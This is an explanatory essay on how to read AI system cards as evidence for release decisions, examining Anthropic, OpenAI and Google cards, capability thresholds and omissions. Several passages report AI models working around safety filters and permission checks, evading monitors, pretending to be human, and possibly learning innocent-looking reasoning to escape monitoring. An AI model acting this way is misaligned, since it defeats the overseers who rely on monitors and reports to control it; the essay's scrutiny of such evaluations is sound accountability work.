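# System Cards as Evidence: Do They Justify Releasing an AI Model, and Do Stated Processes Predict Developers' Conduct?

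## What a system card is and what a release decision has to show

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes about a model or product when releasing it. It contains results from tests the developer ran before release, a description of the safeguards (measures that limit harm, such as refusal training, automated filters and access restrictions), and often the developer's reasons for considering the release acceptable. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (which makes Claude) all publish such documents, though some developers call them model cards. Most readers are outsiders who cannot rerun most of the tests and were not present when the developer decided to release the system.

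Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a typical recent example. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users and blocks less of that work. The card is more than 200 pages long and covers weapons-related biology, hacking ability, and the model's honesty, apparent welfare and skill at office work, among other topics. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

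### How the form grew

The first cards were short and were meant to help firms judge whether a model suited a job. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to any trained model they release. Researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only once the systems were in use. The proposed card would therefore give the model's version, its suitable and unsuitable uses (which the paper compared to warning labels on food and toys), and its measured performance, split by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. The paper included sample cards for a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. It did not address whether a developer should release a model at all, a question that hardly arises for a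 smile detector.

Meta was using the term "system card" by February 2022, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. Meta's researchers argued that a card for one model misses how several models work together inside a product. OpenAI gave the agency a related reason for preferring system cards: a system's effects depend partly on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, which are not properties of the model. Promptfoo's *System Cards Go Hard*, a trade blog post, tentatively identifies the 2022 card for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as the first published system card, and dates OpenAI's regular practice from GPT-4 in March 2023.

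The GPT-4 technical report also set a precedent for leaving out information. NTIA noted that OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the training compute or how it built the dataset. Meta followed within a few months. It had broken down LLaMA's training data by source, but for LLaMA 2 it offered little more than the phrase "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that an outsider comparing such documents cannot tell whether a developer withheld a detail or did not know it.

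Meanwhile, system cards got longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, puts the assessment in the June 2024 Claude 3.5 card at 6 pages and the April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview card at more than 200. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the Claude 3.5 document was an addendum to Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card*. Still, the card Anthropic published in June 2026 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

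The terms "model card" and "system card" have never had settled meanings, so readers have to check what a document covers rather than rely on its title. Anthropic switched from "model card" to "system card" with Claude 3.7. OpenAI still uses both, and in late 2026 its *Deployment safety* page listed a "model card" for a single image classifier beside "system cards" for whole products.

### The documents around the card

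Two other kinds of document from the same developer bear on any card. One is the safety framework, a policy that the developer writes in advance and revises from time to time. In it the developer sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a different decision about release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", the higher threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release. (Both companies also have frameworks written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union.)

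The other is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes at intervals to assess the danger from all its models together. The company uses each system card to explain what the new model changes. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models and actions as of July 15. That report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less sure. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 started from the new estimate. Splitting the assessment this way avoids repetition, but it means part of the argument for a release may be in a document published weeks earlier.

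Cards also change after publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by the end of that month the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had entries for three later dates. On September 9 the company expanded its description of the limits of its behaviour tests. On September 22 it corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had run with a wrong configuration. Anyone asking what OpenAI told the public on release day needs the first edition.

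### What the decision has to establish

Older industries have a settled procedure for this kind of judgement, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) summarises from the international standards. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe each harm would be, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. For an AI release, the developer therefore has to establish five things: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether the safeguards hold, what risk remains, and whether that risk is acceptable given the benefits and the alternatives.

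Ability comes first because it limits how much harm a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It ran some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) with the safeguards removed, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

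A model's behaviour is a separate question from its capabilities. A model that can break into a computer may never try it unasked, or it may do so to finish a task. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, there could still be nearly 100 cases in every million completions.

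A release decision also has to show how hard people tried to get past the safeguards and how far they got. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so any difference in risk between the public version and the restricted one comes from the filters and the vetting of users.

The danger that remains is called the residual risk. Anthropic describes its residual risk for known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible" and refers readers to the risk report for the reasons.

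No test can settle whether a risk of that size is acceptable. Two people may agree on the residual risk and disagree about release, because they value the benefits differently or because one of them profits while the other bears only the risk. The answer also depends on what else the developer could have done, such as delaying release to improve the filters, withholding the model, or limiting access. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it would at first reserve the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers. Showing improvements over the previous model helps justify release only if the previous model was itself acceptable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company calling its evaluations "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", so an outsider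 would also want to know the other parts.

### Why some releases need more evidence than others

Examining every model as if it could help to build a weapon would be wasteful. Ziosi and colleagues list proportionality among the principles of risk management, and developers already apply it. Anthropic (2026) explains in the model report on its Transparency Hub that it ran only automated biology tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model. For its most capable (frontier) models, it also runs tests with human experts and participants. Lighter testing seems reasonable for less capable models, provided that they are ranked correctly, and mostly they are. But Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, so a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at something that matters.

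Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that outside checks scale in the same way, with a basic level of assurance for frontier AI generally and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors at the stricter level would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements.

Reversibility matters as much as the size of the harm. Suppose a mistaken release does the same amount of harm every week until the developer withdraws the model. If withdrawal takes a year instead of two weeks, the chance of a mistake must be 26 times smaller to keep the expected harm the same, and the developer can only achieve that with better evidence.

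Developers can switch off a model that runs on their own servers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research centre Simula, recounts that Anthropic shut down both models for every user worldwide to comply with a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies. Even with a hosted model, some harm, such as the theft of a database, remains after the shutdown.

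A model can pose risks before its release. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI writes that its framework therefore required safeguards even for internal deployment, meaning use within the company. OpenAI published the system card only after that use had begun.

### Results, reasons and procedures

A developer can use a system card to disclose results, justify a decision or describe a process. A card that does one of these well may still do the others poorly.

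Disclosure is the simplest purpose of a system card. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and it considers any score above 0.80 notable. A biologist can learn from those scores without having a view on whether Anthropic should have released the model.

To justify the release, Anthropic has to connect such numbers to its decision. It argues from these and other results that the model may have crossed CB-1, lists the filters, access controls and other protections it applies at that level, and concludes that they keep the remaining risk low. A critic can dispute any of these steps. The virology tasks might be a poor guide to real weapons work, for example, or the filters might let dangerous content through. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, an essay on these documents, argues that the strength of the best cards is that they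 let a reader follow a test result through to a risk classification and then to the case for deployment.

An account of process describes who decides whether to release a model and by what steps. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews internal reports, assesses the residual risk and advises top management on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. This description is not evidence about any particular model. A committee with excellent rules can approve a bad release, and outsiders cannot tell from the description what the committee saw or whether management took its advice.

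The AI Research Center points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that a system card is usually the developer's own account, and that disclosing the basis for a decision doesn't prove the decision right. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems or the companies behind them. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, what they do publish takes expertise to interpret, and firms in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

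There is also a good case for publishing system cards. Outsiders know from Astra's card that OpenAI found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes able to evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. Without the card, critics would have had to discover this themselves or trust the company's general assurances.

An outsider therefore needs to judge two things. The first is whether the card contains enough to tell if this release was justified. The second is whether the process the developer describes gives reason to expect responsible conduct, including on the next model and in matters that no card covers. The first judgment depends on the evidence and reasoning for a single release. For the second, an outsider also needs to know what the developer did in the past, especially when following its own process was burdensome.

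## Reconstructing the release argument from the card

A developer rarely sets out its case for release in one place. It may state the decision in the introduction, keep the rule behind it in a separate policy, and spread the evidence over a hundred pages of test results. To reconstruct the argument, a reader has to find the decision, the rule behind it, the claims about capability thresholds, the evidence for each claim, the safeguards that the claims rely on, and the person or committee that approved the release.

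The first step is to identify the decision, because "release" can mean opening a model to the developer's own staff, a few partners, vetted customers or everyone. Evidence that is good enough for partners may be far too weak for the public. The second step is to identify the rule, meaning the version of the safety framework in force and what it requires. A reader who knows the decision and the rule can skip much of the card. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview spends roughly 75 pages on the model's apparent welfare, its general benchmark scores and staff members' impressions of it, and little of that bears on who should have access.

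### What the wording of a threshold claim commits a developer to

Threshold claims need slow reading. Small changes in wording alter both what the developer has to prove and what it has to do next.

"Does not cross" means that the model lacks the ability the threshold describes, so one convincing demonstration of that ability refutes it. If the claim is true, the developer owes none of the extra safeguards that its framework attaches to the threshold. This wording therefore spares the developer the most work and needs the best evidence.

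When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, it means its tests can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one above it. The developer's framework determines whether it must act on that doubt. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic sorted its tests by whether a result could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. If a model fails an easy task that a larger ability requires, it probably lacks that ability. Passing doesn't show that a model has the ability, so the task stops being informative once models start passing it.

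Sometimes a developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold as a precaution. It must then apply the required safeguards without conceding that the model has the capability, so a critic should spend less time on the capability tests and more on the filters and access controls. Anthropic acknowledges that when its safeguards are already sufficient, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. That seems reasonable, but outsiders then learn less about how far past the threshold the model might be.

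"Risk is very low" is a claim about the outcome, which depends on safeguards and access as well as on the model. The claim could be true of an extremely dangerous model that only ten people can use, and become false if the developer gave ten million more people access to the same model. A developer that relies on this claim therefore has to keep the conditions behind it in place. Because the ratings are words rather than probabilities, a reader can more safely compare one of Anthropic's ratings with another than with a nuclear regulator's figure.

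### The Claude Mythos Preview card, step by step

Anthropic made two decisions about Mythos Preview. On February 24, 2026, it opened an early version to its own staff after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first such review it had arranged before wide internal use. On April 7, it announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity work.

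This was the first card Anthropic wrote under version 3 of the RSP. Earlier versions required Anthropic to decide which level of safeguards each model needed. Version 3 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how it changes that report's analysis (outsiders have disputed when this discussion was due). The card's argument is therefore largely a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous report.

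**Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic gives no firm answer on whether the model crosses CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. It writes that confidence is hard to come by and applies the safeguards anyway, in effect treating the model as having crossed the threshold. The evidence was mixed by Anthropic's own standards. More than a dozen specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model, and their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the level Anthropic counts as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. The model also passed the benchmarks on two long virology tasks and on a set of virology questions with images. In another trial, biologists with PhDs had to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, fewer than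 with earlier models, but Anthropic would have considered the result notable only below 1.8.

The safeguards for this threshold include real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for finding ways around them, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic concludes that they make the risk "very low but not negligible" and gives its reasons in the risk report. It adds that the reward scheme and threat intelligence would draw on its publicly available models, because so few people could use this one.

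**New weapons.** Anthropic says outright that Mythos Preview does not cross CB-2, the threshold for new weapons of catastrophic power. None of the specialists gave the model the top rating of 4. Anthropic would have wanted that rating from at least three of them, and from at least a third of the panel, before seeing a sign of CB-2 ability. Ten biologists spent up to 16 hours each planning a catastrophic scenario with the model, and the graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. On an unpublished RNA design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, the model's average result beat three-quarters of 57 human specialists but not the best of them. Because Anthropic states these benchmarks, a reader can see what results would have counted against its conclusion.

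The argument is weaker on what the threshold means. At the time, the RSP's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic concedes that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already do that, simply by making such teams more productive. It applied a narrower test, which required a step change like the one a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The narrower test may well be better, since a threshold that every useful science assistant crosses can't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. But Anthropic decided what its rule meant while assessing a model that the rule was supposed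 to constrain.

Anthropic called the risk "very low" for the threshold that it treated the model as crossing, and "low (with substantial uncertainty)" for the one that it said the model did not cross. Readers therefore can't infer from "does not cross" that the risk is lower.

**Automated AI research.** Anthropic worries that AI could speed up its own development in a feedback loop. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition.

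Anthropic used to back such conclusions with a set of research tasks that models could not do well enough. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. On one task it made code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain with eight hours of human work. Because the tasks no longer provided that evidence, Anthropic looked at the overall trend in its models' abilities. If the trend had been steady, Anthropic could have been fairly sure that AI wasn't accelerating progress. But Mythos Preview was above the trend, so the conclusion depended on the claim that the extra gains came from something other than AI doing research.

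Anthropic acknowledges how much weaker this is. It calls trend analysis "highly noisy and backward-looking" and describes staff reports about the model as inherently subjective. It holds the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", but later in the card it describes "a moderate decrease" in confidence. Both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only the milder one would not learn that Anthropic's confidence was the lowest so far.

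**Misalignment** is the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview has enough access and ability for this threat to apply, so it has to argue that the residual risk is acceptable, rather than that the model falls short of a threshold. It makes that argument in a separate document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

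The argument there has two parts, because the model would have to attempt a harmful action and succeed for harm to occur. Anthropic judges how likely an attempt is from behaviour tests, monitoring of training, use by its staff, and experience with earlier models, which had shown no signs of pursuing dangerous hidden goals. It gives that experience less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than usual. It then considers whether its monitoring and security would catch or block a harmful action. It rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

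Anthropic also reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considers them tolerable at this level of ability but says the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It redacted parts of the document, some to prevent misuse and some for commercial reasons. Three days after publication, it clarified that the staff who stress-tested its system for monitoring training had attacked only one key component of it.

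The misalignment rating applies only to the limited release. Anthropic left dangers from outside use out of that assessment because the model was not generally available. For CB-2, which covers new weapons, Anthropic says the risk would stay low even with general access. So the card and its companion document contain an argument for wide release with respect to new weapons, but not misalignment. The one-line risk summaries don't show this difference.

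Anthropic's specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how the model affects the analysis in the last risk report. That is a ruling on the risk assessment, not a decision about access. When Anthropic explains why it chose a few partners over the public, it identifies the decision-maker only as "we" ("we decided").

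### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic limited access largely because of Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. That skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it, so Anthropic chose to give defenders access first. None of the conclusions above accounts for this decision. If anything, they favor a wider release, since Anthropic found catastrophic risks to be low across all of them.

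In a footnote, Anthropic adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This may be partly because "catastrophic" in the RSP covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. In Anthropic's separate framework for regulatory compliance, the word includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A wave of break-ins could therefore ruin thousands of firms without being catastrophic in the RSP's sense.

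One way to read the footnote is that the formal process did not govern the choice. Anthropic built a model too dangerous to sell openly, but its policy for handling dangerous models did not require it to hold the model back. On this reading, the many pages of RSP evaluations cover questions that turned out not to matter for access, and the decision depended on what Anthropic's leaders thought that spring.

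The other reading is that Anthropic's judgement went beyond what the process required. A safety framework sets a minimum and can't anticipate every danger, so outsiders should want a company to act when it notices one the framework doesn't list. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, gives this reading some support in his post *Claude Mythos*. He contrasts the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of its GPT-2 language model, when the company did not know what effect machine-written text would have. He writes that Anthropic was not acting on "an amorphous fear", because anyone with a credit card could have obtained unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

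These readings are compatible. The case that Anthropic showed good judgement in this release is persuasive, because it named a specific danger, reported tests of it, and chose a form of access that reduced the danger while keeping some of the benefit. The missing requirement matters more for predicting the next release. An outsider could not have worked out the April decision from the RSP, and cannot tell from it how good at hacking another model would have to be before Anthropic withheld that one too. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously this time, but it could choose differently under more commercial pressure.

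### How much reasoning two other cards contain

Seven months later, on November 9, 2026, Anthropic made a release decision that was harder to defend. It released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access, the same split as with version 5.1. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to all users because of the model's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. Both can be true if the old filters stopped a lot of harmless work. But weaker filters would also block fewer requests, so the claim of robustness needs separate evidence.

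On misalignment, the argument is unusually easy to follow. Anthropic's August risk report broke the case into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities (Claim 1) and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3). In the new card, Anthropic went through the claims and marked what had changed. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), Anthropic judged that the model's covert abilities had grown, but not enough to overturn Claim 1. Greater ability had also weakened one supporting point under Claim 3 and another under Claim 4, but Anthropic thought both claims still had more than enough support. It left the other five unchanged and kept the risk at "low".

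Mowshowitz likes this method and tentatively agrees with the rating. He worries that, because releases are so frequent, Anthropic could dismiss each small change in turn and keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible. A comparison can also fail when the assessment of the baseline model changes. In July, Anthropic supported Claude Opus 5 partly by noting that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. The company gave up that rating a month later.

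The reasoning on new weapons is less complete. Anthropic again concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. Graders estimated that participants in one exercise would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion and asks what higher number would have changed it.

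Mowshowitz rejects the card's conclusion on AI research. Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Mowshowitz cites an estimate that AI progress was running at 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The threshold was 2, and 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation gave 2 or more. He argues that Anthropic therefore cannot rule out that the model crossed the threshold, and should have treated it as having done so.

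He wasn't alone in thinking the threshold was near or already crossed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In Anthropic's favour, METR attributed most but not all of the faster progress to AI, and Anthropic had said in April that only the share caused by AI should count. An overall speed-up of 1.88 could therefore count as a smaller figure under the rule. That supports "probably does not cross", which is a weaker claim than "does not cross" and would justify more caution.

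One day after the card's date, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share offering to say that it had met the AI research threshold. As Zinner notes, the two documents don't contradict each other, because the card concerned one model and the prospectus concerned the company's expected progress. But the RSP threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration, so the statement about Mythos 5.2 addressed only part of the threshold. Readers need to know whether a threshold applies to one model or to the whole company before they can be reassured by a statement about the model.

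OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 also had to support the release of a leading model for general use, and it contains the outline of an argument. OpenAI rated the model High, the lower of its two thresholds, in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It said the model was not Critical in cybersecurity because it could not build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. This is a "does not cross" claim based on a published definition, and it is more exact than Anthropic's claim about CB-2.

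Mowshowitz nonetheless called the card "stingy" and its tests "pretty thin" in his thezvi review, *GPT 5.5*. He was not confident the tests would have revealed new dangerous abilities or alignment problems. OpenAI ran separate tests of GPT-5.5-Pro, the same model with far more computing power, only in selected areas. Pro often did much better in those tests, but OpenAI left the previous Pro model off the charts, so readers could not tell how much had changed. OpenAI also found GPT-5.5 more prone than its predecessor to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers. It suggested that false positives might explain the increase and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer that lacks time to check a possible flaw in its own test has to assume the worst until it has checked.

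Yet Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.5 unlikely to pose big new risks. He relied on his overall impression, including how early users were reacting, and judged the model far enough from dangerous for that to suffice. His verdict favoured the release but owed little to the card. A short card might be all that a modest upgrade needs, and Anthropic's much longer one did not settle the dispute about AI research. But the longer card let a critic assess its claims separately. Mowshowitz could accept those on weapons and misalignment, reject the one on AI research, and give a reason each time, whereas with GPT-5.5 he had to rely on the model's general reputation.

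### Questions to answer from any card

| Question | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|
| What did the developer decide? | Who gets which version, and when, including its own staff |
| Did a rule require that decision? | The framework, its version and the relevant requirement, or an admission that none applied |
| What does the developer claim about each threshold? | "Does not cross", "cannot rule out" or "treated as crossing", and whether the threshold concerns one model or the whole company |
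| What result would have changed the claim? | A stated benchmark, with the model's score beside it |
| Which safeguards does the conclusion need? | A list, with evidence that they work for this form of release |
| What risk remains? | A rating, the conditions it assumes, and any earlier assessment it builds on |
| Who signed off, and on what? | A named role or committee, and whether it approved the risk assessment, the release or both |

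## Checking what the card leaves out

A system card can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a fact that undoes the developer's argument for release. For example, the developer may have tested a different model from the one it sold, or compared the new model only with a predecessor that was easy to beat. Such gaps are easier to find with a list of the models customers get, including their settings and safeguards, because a reader can check each important result against it.

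### Matching the tests to the product

GPT-5 is good to practise on because OpenAI sold several models under that name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router in ChatGPT sent each question to a fast model, gpt-5-main, or to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. A "pro" setting let gpt-5-thinking use more computing power by working in parallel.

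Dates and labels show which version of a model the testers had. OpenAI published the card on August 7, 2025. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models on biology, had used a July 13 version of gpt-5-thinking and a July 26 "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse. Helpful-only versions are meant to reveal abilities that refusals would hide, but on a test about human pathogens this one scored 42.9%, below the July 13 version's 53.7%. An outsider can't tell what caused the gap because the versions differed in both date and training. The gap was more than twice the one between the July 13 version and OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, which scored 58.3%.

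Findings about a model's abilities may still hold if they come from an earlier checkpoint, because a few more weeks of training in how to behave will probably not teach the model virology. Refusals and honesty can change in those weeks, so for them a reader should look for tests of the final version.

In SecureBio's longer biology tasks, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt. The helpful-only version did substantially better than experienced humans across these tasks and scored 0.975 out of 1 on one DNA-design task. A release argument needs both results, because someone who saw only the refusals might think the model harmless, and someone who saw only the 0.975 might think OpenAI was giving that ability to everyone. The argument should use the helpful-only results to measure the danger and the refusals to assess how much the safeguards reduce it. If a developer measured the danger with safeguards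 on and then subtracted something for the safeguards, it would be counting them twice.

The GPT-5 system card focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main and puts results for the other models in an appendix, but ChatGPT users got whichever model a router picked. On jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. The product's risk therefore depends on how often the router picks each model, and perhaps on whether an attacker can phrase a request so that it goes to the weaker one. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models, so those proportions could change without a new model or a new card. Because OpenAI published separate figures, a cautious reader can at least assume the worse one.

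**Untested variants.** Developers sometimes don't test a variant because a similar one has passed. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it did not repeat its safety evaluations in the pro setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusals but less so for abilities, since a model that fails a task at first may succeed with more attempts. In the same card, OpenAI reports that an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, solved a simulated network attack once in 30 tries, after failing all 16 tries for its own card.

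Size and product name are also poor guides to which model poses more risk. Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five network scenarios, but gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice in 30 tries. With hints, the mini version became the first model in these tests to solve a harder scenario. OpenAI still judged the mini version's cyber risk to be below the High threshold.

Google's high-compute setting, Deep Think, raises the same question. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but no separate one for the Gemini 3 version. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a discussion on thezvi, includes one defence of this. If developers measured what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and good supporting software, releasing Deep Think would add little to the risk they had already measured. But few benchmarks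 so far test models this way, and Deep Think's scores on some benchmarks jumped sharply.

### Comparisons that flatter

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new frontier model on September 30. In his thezvi review of the safety documents, Mowshowitz complained that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both older models, so that Argon won every comparison. He thought this was clearest in the results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and saw several other cases.

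Either comparison would be defensible. Google's list dates the Flash card to September 2026 and the 3.1 Pro card to February, so Flash is the more recent model, while 3.1 Pro belongs to the more powerful line. Switching between them is a problem because a reader who sees only improvements can't tell whether Argon did worse than one of the two on some tests. A reader can check by drawing a grid with the tests down the side and the earlier models across the top, filling in the published scores, and looking at the blanks. Some blanks will have ordinary explanations, such as a test that didn't exist when the older model came out. If they keep falling where the older model was probably strong, the developer should explain the omissions.

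OpenAI avoided the problem in the GPT-5 card by committing near the start to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. It then had to report that gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o, by a statistically significant margin, on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexually exploitative outputs to be of low severity.

### Silence about training

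Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. If a developer penalises suspicious-looking reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Monitoring would then miss the behaviour, and the system card would falsely reassure readers.

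In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not disclose whether they trained models against their written reasoning. OpenAI claimed that it did not train this way. Greenblatt found Anthropic's silence striking because its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough, with a section on how faithfully the model's reasoning reflected what it was doing. He took the silence as some evidence that Anthropic did train this way, but allowed that the company might not have got round to mentioning it. Anthropic later clarified its practice in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. A commenter then noticed that the information was missing again from the card for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps by mistake.

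So one disclosure doesn't answer the question for the next model, and a reader has to check every card. Google answered it for Argon in a passage that thezvi quotes, where it says it avoids "training directly against our monitors" and does not use the monitors' output as a training signal.

Such statements need to be read as carefully as threshold claims. A developer could truthfully say that it put no direct pressure on the model's reasoning, even if it started the training from examples that its staff had picked because the reasoning looked good. Greenblatt thought some training of this sort might be harmless, but he wanted developers to publish enough for others to decide. If that would reveal too much, he wanted them to tell an independent group such as METR, which could publish its conclusions.

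Sometimes the missing information is in another document. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the entries on architecture, training data and data processing all refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Those entries don't explain what Google changed between the two models, which someone judging the new release would want to know.

### What disclosure scores measure

Several groups have tried to count omissions across the industry. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks developers a fixed set of questions, gives one point or none for each, and publishes its reasons. The latest results used here are from December 2025. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored 3 out of 18 on the opening questions, which cover training data. For 11 of those questions, it replied at least in part that the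 information was proprietary.

The marking is strict in places. Anthropic lost a point on data processing because it described its methods as "including deduplication and classification", which left the list open. But a developer can earn the point about its data workers' pay and protections by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, and it shows that a high score isn't evidence of good conduct.

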